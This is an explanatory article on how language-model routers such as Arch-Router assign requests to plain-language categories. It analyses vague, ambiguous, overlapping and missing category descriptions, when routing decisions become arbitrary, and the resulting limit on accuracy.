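# Ambiguous and overlapping category descriptions in automated routing

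## How a router applies categories written in plain language

A router is a program that assigns each incoming request to one destination from a fixed list, such as a language model, a software tool or a department. The list might have entries for "review contract clauses" and "analyze legal documents", each leading to a different language model. A question about a non-disclosure agreement fits both entries, but the router must still send it to one model. This example comes from *Arch-Router* (Tran, Paracha and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from the startup Katanemo Labs about its own router.

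A category is a class of requests that share a destination, and its description is the plain-language text the router uses to identify which requests belong in it. The policy author is the person who writes the categories and their descriptions, and the requester is the person whose request the router handles. They are sometimes the same person, as when a programmer sets up routing for their own coding assistant.

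### Categories on one side, models on the other

Arch-Router is a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it has one job, which is to match a conversation to a category. The policy author supplies a set of categories C = {c₁, …, cₖ}. The paper calls each one a route policy and defines it as a pair, cᵢ = (nᵢ, dᵢ), where nᵢ is a unique name and dᵢ is a description. Two functions then do the work. F takes the request q together with the whole set C and returns one category. T takes that category and returns a model. The full router R is one applied after the other:

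R(q) = T(F(q, C))

Splitting the job this way keeps information about the models out of F. If the policy author has assigned "code generation" to one model and a better one comes out next month, the author changes a single entry in T and doesn't need to retrain F. Adding a category needs no retraining either, because C is an input to F. Changing T leaves every request in the category it had before, but adding or rewording a category changes the options F chooses from, so it can also pull in requests that used to go to categories the author didn't edit.

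Tran and colleagues contrast this with routers that predict which model will perform best on a request, often to decide whether a cheaper model will do. Those routers learn about particular models during training, so they usually need retraining when the pool of models changes. They also take the judgment of quality away from the user. In Arch-Router's framework, the policy author makes that judgment when filling in T, and the router only has to apply the author's categories faithfully. A request can therefore be matched to the right category and still get a poor answer, if the policy author assigned a poor model to that category.

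Later software has made T slightly more flexible. In the early Arch gateway, the program that Katanemo built around the router, the policy author wrote each description inside the entry for a particular model, as the examples in Arch's *LLM Routing* show. Its successor, an open-source program named Plano, lists the categories separately and lets each lead to several models. According to Plano's *LLM Routing*, the first model listed for a category is the default and the rest are fallbacks for when it fails. The cloud-computing company DigitalOcean, which built a commercial router on Plano, added a step that can rank the candidates by current price or response time. These changes don't affect F, which still has to choose a category first.

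The paper also suggests dividing the list into domains and actions. A domain is a subject, such as law or finance, and an action is an operation, such as summarizing or generating code. If a request is too vague to match any action, the router can fall back on the domain. For example, "I have a question about Python" names no operation, but it clearly concerns programming, so it can go to a general programming category. This works only if the policy author has written such a category, so Plano tells authors always to include one.

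Domain and action guide the person writing the categories, but the router doesn't receive them as separate fields. The example Katanemo published with the model lists five categories for a coding assistant side by side: code generation, bug fixing, performance optimization, API help (an API is the interface through which one program uses another) and "programming". The last is described as "Answering general programming questions, theory, or best practices". No label marks it as the broad category, so the router has to infer this from the wording. A question about a bug is arguably a programming question too, so the fallback creates some overlap by design.

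### The routing prompt

Arch-Router is a language model, and its prompt, the text it receives as input, begins by stating the task, which is to find the best-suited route. The prompt then lists each category's name and description, followed by the conversation so far. It ends with three instructions. If the user's latest intent is irrelevant or already fulfilled, the model should answer "other". Otherwise, it should analyze the descriptions and find the best match for the latest intent. Finally, it should reply with only the name of the matching route, exactly as listed.

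In Katanemo's example, the user pastes an error message about a missing attribute in a Python module and asks for a fix. The model returns the name "bug_fixing", and ordinary software looks up the destination.

For the contract question, it matters that this prompt calls for the best match but has no instruction for when two descriptions match equally well. The answer also has room for only one name, so it can't show that there was a second candidate or that the choice was close.

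The training data have the same format. Tran and colleagues used language models to generate categories from industry classifications, academic tests and software documentation, then to write conversations that fit them. To make the data harder, they mixed in off-topic messages, added misleading categories to the list, or deleted the correct one. Each of the roughly 43,000 samples pairs a conversation with the full list and a single correct answer, with no separate label for a request that two categories fit equally well.

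The policy author also has to supply a destination for "other". Arch users are told to name a default model for requests that match nothing. In Hugging Face's *Chat UI*, open-source chat software that can use Arch-Router, "other" requests go by default to a category for casual conversation.

The router may not receive the whole conversation, either. When a conversation is too long, DigitalOcean's version keeps the most recent turns. If the last message alone is too long, it cuts out the middle, using roughly 60% of the allowed length for the start of the message and 40% for the end. The reasoning is that people tend to frame a task at the beginning of a long message and put the request at the end. That seems sensible, but the router then can't use a detail in the middle that would have separated two categories.

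### Embeddings, classifiers and language models

Arch-Router's method is only one way of matching requests to categories. An older and cheaper one compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a trained model computes from a piece of text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows a and b point in the same direction:

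cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, with two-number embeddings, a request at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.80 against a description at (1, 0) and 0.96 against one at (0.6, 0.8), so the router picks the second. The router can compute the descriptions' embeddings in advance, so each new request requires only one embedding and a few multiplications. Some routers of this kind compare the request with stored examples instead of descriptions. According to Tran and colleagues, OrchestraLLM finds the past dialogues most similar to the current one and chooses the destination by a vote over their destinations.

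A trained classifier learns its categories from requests that people have labeled with the right category. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those labels. The classifier has one output for each category and chooses the category with the highest output. A written description, if there is one, guides the people who label the examples, but the classifier never receives it. How the classifier applies a category therefore depends on the examples with that label, even if they don't fit the description. The set of outputs is also fixed, as Tran and colleagues point out, so adding a category requires new examples and another round of training.

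A language model that receives the whole list of categories along with the request, as Arch-Router does, can compare the descriptions with one another, which a router that embeds each text separately cannot do. It can also use what it learned before it was trained for routing. Neither "review contract clauses" nor "analyze legal documents" mentions non-disclosure agreements, but a language model can connect the term with both because it appeared often in the model's training data. A general-purpose model can also do this job with a suitable prompt, but more slowly. In DigitalOcean's figures, Arch-Router took about 51 milliseconds per decision, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large general model from early 2025, took about 1,450. Some systems therefore combine methods. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router can use an outside language model for requests too complex for pattern matching or classification.

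Criticism of the older methods comes largely from people with a rival product. When Arch's developers released Arch-Router, they wrote that embedding-based routers work for simple tasks but break down in real conversations, where users change the subject midway. This is plausible, since a router that matches each message in isolation has little context when someone types "do the same for New York". Tran and colleagues add that task-based routers struggle where the boundaries between tasks blur or overlap, but that is harder to count in Arch-Router's favor because the paper's own contract example has the same overlap.

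### Tools, skills, agents and customer service

So far the destinations have been language models, but F returns only a category name, which can be mapped to any destination, including a tool. A tool is a function that a language model can request from the surrounding application, such as a web search or a database lookup. The application runs it and returns the result to the model, according to DigitalOcean's documentation. The model typically receives a list of tool names and descriptions and has to pick from it, much as Arch-Router does with categories. It must then fill in the tool's arguments, such as the city for a weather lookup. Plano recommends separate models for that step because its router handles only the matching.

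Agent skills follow the same pattern. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, and a skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in a particular form. The agent has a list of skill names with short descriptions, and it loads a skill's full instructions only when a request seems to call for them.

A router can also choose among whole agents. Plano-Orchestrator, the successor to Arch-Router, does this with a similar prompt. The sample code in Katanemo's *Plano-Orchestrator-4B* reduces each agent to its name and description and puts these pairs where the routes would go. Unlike the older prompt, this one allows an answer with several names or none. In a travel demonstration by Plano, a user asks about the weather in Paris and flights from New York, and the router calls a weather agent and then a flight agent. Each part of that request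 clearly belongs to one agent. The non-disclosure question, however, is a single request that could fit two routes, and allowing several names in the answer does not by itself settle which route the policy author wanted.

Customer service was sorting requests long before routers used categories written in plain language. This sorting is called intent classification, where an intent is what the requester wants to get done, such as canceling an order or reporting a lost card. Traditionally, a trained classifier assigned the intent. In a DigitalOcean tutorial, a router instead sorts a support bot's requests by task definitions. Tran and colleagues also turned intents into routing categories when they tested Arch-Router on CLINC-150, a public collection of requests labeled by intent. They had a language model write a description for each label.

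### Use in late 2026

Arch-Router reached the general public in October 2025, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, relaunched its free chat site. In *HuggingChat Omni*, a staff member posting as victor announced that Arch-Router would now choose the model for every message. For example, it assigned a request for help choosing between two job offers to a decision-support category and sent it to a DeepSeek reasoning model. The documentation for *Chat UI*, the software behind the site, still listed a router in mid-2026, which shows that the software supports routing but not that the public site still runs Arch-Router.

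The successor, Plano-Orchestrator, has a clearer record. DigitalOcean (2026) announced in April that it had bought Katanemo Labs, and by June Plano-Orchestrator was choosing categories for DigitalOcean's Inference Router, a paid inference service that sends customers' requests to a range of models. Customers could write their own categories or use ready-made ones. DigitalOcean's *GenAI Inference Router*, dated August, lists 23 ready-made categories, from translation to bug fixing. DigitalOcean wrote that it offered them partly because most accuracy problems in practice began with how customers worded their descriptions.

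DigitalOcean's *Recent Release Notes* (2026) describe a single managed router, introduced on October 12, that needs no categories from the customer. Under the terms that DigitalOcean (2026) issued the same day, the new router "assigns the request to a use case" and then picks the model with the highest benchmark score for that use case, adjusted for the customer's preferences. The service still sorts requests into categories, but DigitalOcean now defines them instead of the customer.

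DigitalOcean's documents conflict on what happened to custom routers. The terms list custom tasks among the features removed. *How to Use Inference Router*, also dated October 12, states that existing custom routers still work and that customers can create new ones through the API, and it includes a sample request containing a category description. The release notes also state that existing routers continue to serve requests. Most likely, customers can still write their own descriptions through the API but have no screen for editing them. Anyone can also run Plano on their own machines, using either Arch-Router or Plano-Orchestrator to match requests to categories, and write every description themselves.

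## Vague, ambiguous, overlapping and missing categories

Router descriptions can be flawed in several ways, and the terms for these flaws are often confused. Tran and colleagues warn that "ambiguous or overlapping policy descriptions" make routing less accurate, and they give the example of the question about a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which someone promises to keep information secret. The descriptions in that example can cause trouble by overlapping, even if neither is ambiguous. A person can understand "review contract clauses" and "analyze legal documents" and still find that a request fits both.

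A description is vague if it has borderline cases, which are requests it neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. It is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. Two categories overlap if some request belongs to both, and a list of categories has a gap if some request belongs to none of them. Vagueness and ambiguity are faults of wording, so an author can find them by reading one description alone. Overlaps and gaps are faults of the whole list. For example, whether "analyze legal documents" overlaps with another category depends on which other categories are in the list.

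### Borderline cases and double meanings

The standard example of a vague word is "tall". A man of 1.8 meters is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, no amount of measuring him or analyzing the concept will settle the matter. "Legal document" is vague too. A signed lease is one and a cake recipe isn't, but a landlord's email agreeing to a lower rent and the rules on the wall of a gym are borderline cases. Such cases produce competing verdicts and ambivalent judgments, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, so two careful people might classify the gym rules differently, and one person might go back and forth.

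Some cases look borderline only because information is missing. If a user pastes in a long file and the router receives just the beginning and the end, it may be unable to determine whether the file is a contract, even though anyone who read the middle would know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these relative borderline cases, as opposed to absolute ones, which no possible inquiry could settle. Unlike the long file, the gym rules would remain borderline even if the router received more text.

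An ambiguous word has separate meanings that a listener has to choose between. "Bank" can mean the edge of a river or a place that keeps money, and no general meaning covers both. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, contrast this with "cousin", which is general rather than ambiguous because its one meaning includes both men and women. They leave generality out of their handbook on ambiguity, but it matters for routing because a general description is likely to cover requests that a narrower one also covers.

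Descriptions can also have two meanings. "Review contract clauses" presumably means checking them for problems, but a law student who wants to review contract clauses before an exam is asking for help with studying. Grammar can also make a description ambiguous, as in "summarize short contracts and emails", where "short" may or may not apply to the emails.

A policy author can clear up an ambiguity by stating which of the two ordinary meanings of "review" they had in mind. To settle a borderline case, the author has to give the term a special meaning, for example by deciding that "legal document" covers only documents a court would enforce. The routing policy may need that meaning, but the author must write it into the description, because a router that learned ordinary English can't get it any other way. Even then, new kinds of requests can bring new borderline cases, a weakness of general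 terms that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture.

A word can be ambiguous, vague or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example of a word that is ambiguous but not obviously vague, and "bald" as one that seems vague but not ambiguous. "Child" is both, because it can mean anyone's offspring or only a young person, and the second meaning has borderline cases.

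Engineers who write software requirements tend to include the reader in their definition of ambiguity. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, call a requirement ambiguous if it has multiple interpretations despite the reader's knowledge of the context. "Generate a dial tone" is clear within one country but ambiguous in an international telephone system, because national standards conflict. Most of the ambiguities they found depended on context in this way. In one requirements document, 54 did, and 4 came from the language alone.

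A router has much less context than the person who wrote its categories. Everyone at an accounting firm knows that "questions about returns" refers to tax returns, but a router with only the descriptions and the conversation might just as easily interpret it as goods that customers send back. The writer will have trouble noticing this ambiguity because they see only one plausible meaning.

People can also resolve an ambiguity without realizing it. Kamsties and colleagues repeat an example in which software must shut off some pumps if the water in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". That could refer to the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum and never noticed the alternatives. With large waves in the tank, the water could then rise dangerously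 high without triggering the shutoff, because each trough would bring the minimum back below the limit. When a router returns only a category name, its interpretation is similarly hidden.

### Descriptions as sets of requests

Sets make it possible to define overlaps and gaps exactly. Let Q be the set of all requests the router might receive, and let Sᵢ be the set of requests that description dᵢ covers. Two categories are disjoint if no request is in both:

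Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ = ∅

The list has full coverage if every request is in at least one category:

S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ = Q

The overlap of two categories is Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ, and any request in it is a double match. The gap is the part of Q outside every Sᵢ. If the categories are disjoint and the list has full coverage, each request has exactly one category, and the descriptions alone determine the right answer.

Businesses use a version of this model in decision tables, where each row is a rule that gives an output for certain inputs. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) treats each input as an axis and each rule as a box in the resulting space. With two inputs, the boxes are rectangles on a plane. Rules overlap where their boxes intersect, and a rule is missing wherever no box covers the space.

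Precisely worded categories can still overlap or leave cases uncovered. Suppose a shop sends refund requests under $100 to an automatic system, and requests from anyone who has been a customer for more than ten years to a senior employee. Neither rule is vague or ambiguous, but a $40 request from a customer of twelve years fits both, and no rule covers a $300 request from someone who joined last week.

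Vague categories needn't overlap. Consider "urgent requests" and "requests that are not urgent". "Urgent" is vague, but wherever one draws the line, every request falls on exactly one side of it, so the pair has no overlap and no gap. The descriptions still give the router no way to place a mildly worried email. Other vague categories rarely overlap in practice because their borderline cases are far apart. "Recipes" and "tax advice" both have fuzzy edges, but few requests come near both. A caterer's question about whether the ingredients for testing a recipe are tax-deductible could belong to either, but how much this overlap matters depends on how often such requests arrive. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a "probable conflict" as one in which two conditions both hold for a non-trivial fraction of real inputs.

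A vague description has no single set Sᵢ, because its boundary is unsettled. One way to handle this is to let the boundary vary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "tall", with a threshold that follows a bell curve centered on 180 centimeters with a standard deviation of 5. The probability that someone's height exceeds the threshold is 50% at 180 centimeters, about 84% at 185 and about 98% at 190. Similarly, a vague description corresponds to many slightly different sets, and it clearly covers a request only if the request is in nearly all of them.

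An ambiguous description also corresponds to more than one set, but the sets are few and can be very different. "Questions about returns" could mean questions about tax forms or about unwanted goods. If the list also has a category for parcel deliveries, the two categories overlap only if "returns" means unwanted goods. An author who has tax forms in mind will therefore miss the overlap when checking the list against their own understanding.

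If conditions are written formally, a computer can check them. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, describes a technique for specifications in a formal table notation. It automatically detects missing cases and nondeterminism, where a specification allows more than one outcome. No comparable calculation can determine exactly which requests fit both "review contract clauses" and "analyze legal documents", so someone has to think of requests and judge which descriptions fit them.

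### Containment, partial overlap and equivalence

Two categories can overlap in three ways. One may contain the other, as "programming" contains "fixing bugs in Python". They may share only some requests, as "translate documents" and "legal questions" share "translate this lease" but each cover many requests that the other doesn't. Or they may cover the same requests in different words, as "bug fixing" and "debugging" do.

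To find out how categories A and B are related, one can look for a request that fits only A and another that fits only B. If both exist, and some other request fits both categories, the categories partially overlap. If only one exists, the category it fits contains the other. If neither exists, the categories are equivalent.

Whether one category contains another or only partly overlaps it affects how an author can resolve the overlap and how much goes wrong. Containment suggests an obvious rule, to prefer the narrower category, but partial overlap suggests none. If the first matching rule wins and a broad rule comes before a narrow one that it contains, the narrow rule can never apply. Liu and colleagues call this "shadowing", a term borrowed from research on firewalls, programs that filter network traffic by checking it against a list of rules. With partial overlap, each rule would still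 apply to the requests that only it covers.

A broad category can also contain several categories that do not overlap with one another. *Redwood* (Larson and Leach, 2022) calls this pattern hierarchical and gives the example of a general banking category that includes both balance inquiries and transfers.

Partial overlap is hard to avoid when one list mixes subjects with operations, as Tran and colleagues recommend with their domains and actions. Nearly every request has both, so every subject category overlaps with every operation category. "Summarize this lease," for example, fits both "law" and "summarizing." Using subject categories only when no operation category fits would remove the overlap, but the author would have to add that condition to a description such as "legal questions."

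### Confusable wording

Two categories are confusable if their descriptions are similar but only one fits the request. "Cancel an order" and "cancel a subscription" share most of their words, and a router might well mix them up. If a customer writes "please end my magazine subscription", the second category is correct, and a better router would choose it. When two categories truly overlap, even a better router can't determine the correct one from the descriptions, so their author has to change them or add a rule.

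Categories can also overlap when their names look unrelated. Larson and Leach point to "search_screening_event" and "movie_listings", which have no words in common.

A confusable pair of categories can be hard to tell from an overlapping one. Liu and colleagues describe a router with a "math" category for college mathematics and abstract algebra, and a "science" category for college physics and chemistry. When someone asks a physics question about the probability of quantum tunneling, the classifier scores "science" at 0.89 and "math" at 0.52, both high enough to count as a match. They call this a calibration conflict because the categories share no subjects and the extra match comes from the classifier.

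Later, however, the same paper treats physics questions as a real overlap between math and science and uses a separate model to handle them. Both treatments are defensible, depending on whether the list of subjects or the category name counts as the description. The lists have no subjects in common, but the names "math" and "science" overlap, since working out a tunneling probability takes a fair amount of mathematics.

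### Five legal requests

The verbs in the NDA example do little to separate the two descriptions. A lawyer asked to "review" or "analyze" a text would read it closely and report on it, although "review" perhaps suggests looking for faults and "analyze" suggests working out what something means. A contract is a kind of legal document, and a clause is part of a contract, so if analyzing a document includes analyzing part of it, "analyze legal documents" covers "review contract clauses".

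An author could instead have meant one category to cover whole documents and the other to cover individual clauses. The two would then overlap less, although a request to go through an entire NDA clause by clause would still fit both. The wording gives no reason to read the categories this way, so the table treats one as containing the other.

| Request | "Review contract clauses" | "Analyze legal documents" | Fault |
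|---|---|---|---|
| Check the non-compete clause in this NDA | Fits | Fits | Overlap |
| Summarize this court judgment | Doesn't fit | Borderline | Vagueness |
| What is an NDA? | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Gap |
| Draft an NDA | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Gap |
| Review the confidentiality section of an employee handbook | Borderline | Borderline | Vagueness, with a possible overlap or gap |

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor. Checking one is clearly both a review of a contract clause and an analysis of part of a legal document. Clearer definitions of "contract" or "document" would not remove this double match, because the request is not a borderline case of either category.

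The court judgment is a legal document but not a contract, so only "analyze legal documents" could fit the request. It is unclear whether summarizing counts as analyzing. A summary that picks out the court's reasoning sounds like analysis, while one that only shortens the text may not. If summarizing doesn't count, no category covers the request.

Neither legal category covers "What is an NDA?", which comes with no document to review or analyze, or "Draft an NDA", which is a request for a document that doesn't exist yet. Both requests resemble the two descriptions in subject matter, so a router that relies on resemblance could easily send them to one of the legal categories. Arch-Router's "other" is meant for irrelevant or fulfilled intents, and in a legal assistant a request to draft an NDA is neither, so the router has no option that fits.

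The handbook request is the hardest to classify. Employers often state in a handbook that it isn't a contract, but courts have sometimes enforced its promises anyway. Whether a handbook is a legal document is also doubtful. A contract is a legal document, so if the handbook counts as a contract, the request fits both categories. If it counts as a legal document but not a contract, only "analyze legal documents" fits. If it is neither, no category covers the request. Reading the particular handbook or adding a definition to the category descriptions might settle the question.

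Tran and colleagues describe their example only as "a query about non-disclosure agreements". Three of the five requests are about NDAs, but only one of those three matches two categories. The paper's example works as a case of overlap if the user has an agreement and wants it reviewed, but a different question about NDAs would match no category.

### Harmful and harmless overlap

An overlap does not affect routing if both categories lead to the same destination. In the notation for Arch-Router, where T gives the model for each category, a double match between cᵢ and cⱼ can change the outcome only if T(cᵢ) ≠ T(cⱼ). If the same model handles contract clauses and legal documents, the non-compete request reaches that model either way. At most, the author loses an accurate count of the requests in each category.

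Decision tables have a setting that controls whether rules may overlap. By default, at most one rule may match any input. Under the "any hit" policy, which Calvanese and colleagues also formalize, several rules may match as long as they all give the same output.

Researchers who study requirements use a different test for ambiguity. They call an ambiguity nocuous, or harmful, if readers interpret it differently, and innocuous if they all interpret it the same way. By analogy, an overlap might be harmless even with two destinations, if everyone would agree that the non-compete request belongs with contract clauses. But that agreement only helps if the router makes the same choice, and the two descriptions include no instruction to do so.

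A harmless ambiguity can also become harmful later. Berry and colleagues point out that all four interpretations in the water tank example would be identical if the surface were always flat, so the ambiguity is dangerous only when there are waves. For a router, the ambiguity may start to matter when a new model is added. Suppose the author hears that the new model is especially good with contracts and assigns it to "review contract clauses", leaving "analyze legal documents" with the old one. The descriptions and the router haven't changed, but the model that checks the non-compete clause now depends on which of the two categories the router picks.

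## What makes a routing decision arbitrary

Tran and colleagues warn that the router may make "arbitrary routing decisions" when a request fits two descriptions, but they don't define "arbitrary". A routing decision is arbitrary if it is settled by something that neither the policy author nor the requester would count as a reason for it. Such a decision can be arbitrary without being random, inconsistent or wrong, although people use the word for all three.

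Suppose a legal assistant receives the request "Check the non-compete clause in this NDA", which fits both "review contract clauses" and "analyze legal documents". A router that flips a coin between the two makes a random decision. A router that sends the request to one category on Monday and the other on Tuesday, with the same list and wording, is inconsistent. A router that sends it to "translate documents" is wrong.

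A random decision isn't arbitrary if the author wants a coin flip, perhaps to compare two models without giving either the easier requests. An inconsistent router may be alternating between two teams because the author wants them to share the work. A wrong decision can also have a reason. If someone pastes in a novel chapter written as a contract, a router might send it to "review contract clauses" because it looks like a contract, which the author would normally count as a good reason. But a coin flip the author never wanted is arbitrary even when it lands on the right category.

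A router that always takes the first matching category on the list is consistent, but it may still be arbitrary. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, give the example of a coach who selects a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. The coach may apply this rule to everyone, but it doesn't help the team win. Similarly, if someone lists the categories alphabetically, "analyze legal documents" comes before "review contract clauses", and the alphabet determines which model checks a non-compete clause. Someone else might choose the same order deliberately, to give analysis priority. The router's output would be identical, so one can't tell whether it is arbitrary without knowing why the list has that order.

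### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew a related distinction in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). People choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they take one despite being indifferent between the options. A shopper facing a shelf of identical cans of soup picks, and would gain nothing by looking for a reason to prefer one can. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, points out that picking is easier than choosing and sometimes makes sense even for government officials.

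*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) lists picking, randomizing, deferring and judging as options when reasons don't settle a choice. A router could do at least the first three, by taking whichever match comes first, choosing one at random or passing the decision to a person.

Unlike the shopper, a router picks for someone else, and the policy author may well prefer one category even when the router has no basis for preferring either. The router's pick does no harm if the author would be equally happy with either model. But if the author assigned contracts to a particular model because it is good with them, the router is picking arbitrarily where the author would have chosen for a reason.

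### From a double match to an arbitrary decision

Tran and colleagues get from overlapping descriptions to arbitrary decisions in a single sentence. In full, the argument might run as follows:

1. Both descriptions match the request.
2. The descriptions are the router's only evidence of what the policy author wants.
3. Nothing in the descriptions ranks one category above the other.
4. The router has to return exactly one category.
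5. Therefore, something other than the author's wishes settles which one it returns.

Two descriptions can both match a request without matching it equally well. If the request is a clear case of one and a borderline case of the other, whoever wrote the descriptions would presumably see that as a reason to choose the clear one. It can be hard to tell an equal match from unreliability in the router. One clue is whether rewording the prompt changes the answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tests this idea on language models that sort texts into two classes, using 64 different prompts for each text. The measure of disagreement is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of prompts that lead to one label. It ranges from 0 when all the prompts agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. Disagreement was often higher on texts that human coders also disagreed about,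 but the strength and even the direction of this relationship varied between models. An answer that changes with the prompt is therefore a reason to check whether both descriptions match, but it doesn't prove that they do.

Besides the descriptions, Arch-Router receives the category names and the conversation, and it has learned from training how such lists usually work. When Tran and colleagues tested it, the correct answer was the exact action for a request if the list contained it, and the broader domain if not. A router that learned from similar data may choose actions over domains even if the descriptions don't include that rule. But this doesn't help with the contract example, because "review" and "analyze" are both actions. The router also doesn't receive the destinations. A person who saw that one category leads to a model specialized in contracts could guess where the author wanted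 an NDA to go.

The claim that nothing ranks the two categories is the weakest part of the argument. A competent reader who sees "review contract clauses" next to "analyze legal documents" will probably infer that contract clauses should go to the more specific category, and the author would probably agree, even though the text doesn't state this ranking. If the general category took every legal document, the specific one would never be used, and people don't usually write a category they never want used.

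This inference works when one category clearly contains the other and the same person wrote both with the whole list in mind. It fails when the categories only partly overlap, as with "translate this lease", because either category would still cover other requests if it lost this one. It is also unreliable when it isn't clear which category is narrower, as when the author meant one legal category for whole documents and the other for single clauses.

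Even when one category clearly contains another, the inference can give the wrong answer. A law firm, for example, might have long sent "review contract clauses" to a cheap outside model. A new compliance officer then adds "analyze legal documents" and assigns it to a model on the firm's own computers, because clients' papers must not leave the building. The officer wants the general category to take precedence but forgot to delete the old one. A reader who saw only the two descriptions would infer that the specific category should take precedence.

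If a single author wrote both descriptions in the contract example, a good reader has some reason to prefer "review contract clauses", and Tran and colleagues are too quick to call the decision arbitrary. But the router also has to rely on that reason. If it returns "review contract clauses" because that category was listed first, as can happen with language models, the decision may be correct but is still arbitrary.

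Returning exactly one category is a design decision. Plano-Orchestrator can return several names, and a router could also ask the requester or abstain. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns medical predictions, reports that groups of models that may abstain are more accurate and conflict less. But a router that abstains still needs somewhere to send the request, and asking the requester takes time. For small requests with little at stake, an author might reasonably prefer a quick arbitrary pick.

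Even if all four premises hold, the decision isn't necessarily arbitrary, because the author might accept whatever breaks the tie. An author who cares about cost has a good reason to accept a router that settles double matches in favor of the cheaper model. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, is harder to defend. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) gives the seed as an example of an arbitrary choice by a developer. It contrasts such choices with intentional ones, which developers make with an understanding of the effects, and conventional ones, which follow habit or convenience. The order of a category list could be any of the three. An author may put urgent matters first on purpose, keep the order of a vendor's template, or add categories as they come to mind.

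### Whose intent counts

Tran and colleagues add that arbitrary decisions "may not align with user intent". They use "user" for both the person who writes the categories and the person who sends the request, and the two can want different things.

Suppose a phone company has a category for "canceling a contract", which leads to a form, and another for "customers who are thinking of leaving", which leads to a sales team that can offer discounts. A customer writes, "I want to cancel because it's too expensive." Both descriptions fit this message. The company wants the sales team to make an offer first, while the customer just wants the form.

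The customer's wishes determine what kind of request this is, but the company decides where requests of that kind should go, so the sales team is the correct destination. The customer may well resent this decision, but it isn't arbitrary, because the company has a reason for it. Sending the customer to the form because of the words "I want to cancel" would be wrong by the company's policy, but it wouldn't be arbitrary either, since the customer would count those words as a reason.

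The company may also never have decided between the form and the sales team. Barocas and colleagues warn that when programmers have to turn an imprecise policy into software, they may fill in the details themselves and so take over the authority to set policy. With a router, nobody has to make that judgment. If the router takes the first match, the order of the list determines whether customers who want to cancel get the form or the sales team.

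### A limit on accuracy

Suppose a router receives 1,000 requests. It handles 800 correctly, and the other 200 fall in the overlap between categories A and B. The author would want 140 of these in A and 60 in B, but nothing in the requests or the descriptions shows which belong in which category.

| How the router settles a double match | Correct decisions in the overlap, on average | Overall accuracy |
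|---|---|---|
| Always A | 140 | 94% |
| A 70% of the time, at random | 116 | 91.6% |
| Coin flip | 100 | 90% |
| Always B | 60 | 86% |

If the router chooses A with probability p, the expected number of correct decisions is

800 + 140p + 60(1 − p) = 860 + 80p

Expected accuracy is highest when p = 1, meaning the router always chooses A. Choosing A 70% of the time, to match the true proportions, does worse because each request moved to B has only a 30% chance of belonging there. More generally, if a share v of all requests falls in the overlap, and a share m of those belongs in the more common category, expected accuracy can't exceed 1 − v(1 − m). Here that limit is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 94%.

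A more capable router can't beat this limit without new information, however well it understands law or English. Its inputs don't show which of the 200 requests belong in B, so any rule that moves some of them to B will, on average, move the same fraction of the 140 that don't belong there as of the 60 that do. A router could do better on one batch by luck, but one that flipped a coin for each request would have less than a one in a hundred million chance of getting more than 140 right.

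Ganesh and colleagues describe a similar limit in machine learning generally. Some information is lost when people reduce the world to data, and no algorithm can recover it. Errors from a limited sample, by contrast, shrink with better data and algorithms. A real router would also misroute some of the other 800 requests, and a more capable one would misroute fewer.

New information raises the limit. If the author added a sentence that settled half of the overlap, and the other half had the same mix of A and B, the router could get 100 requests right from the description and 70 more by always choosing A, which would bring its accuracy to 97%.

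Even reaching 94% takes some information, because the router needs to favor the more common category. With only the descriptions, it might just as easily settle on B and get 86%. Accuracy is also not enough to determine whether the decisions are arbitrary, because a router that always returns A because A comes first on the list scores the same 94% as one that returns A because its author studied past requests and decided to favor the majority.

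### Whether arbitrary decisions wrong anyone

Routing an NDA arbitrarily might lead to a slightly worse answer, but much more is at stake when a router sorts loan applications or requests for public benefits. Scholars disagree about whether arbitrariness in such cases is wrong in itself.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. They think calling a decision arbitrary is best understood as complaining that it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A lender with a poor method of screening borrowers loses money, but it has no duty to borrowers to pursue its profits efficiently. A lender that rejects people because of their race does wrong them, but the wrong is discrimination rather than arbitrariness.

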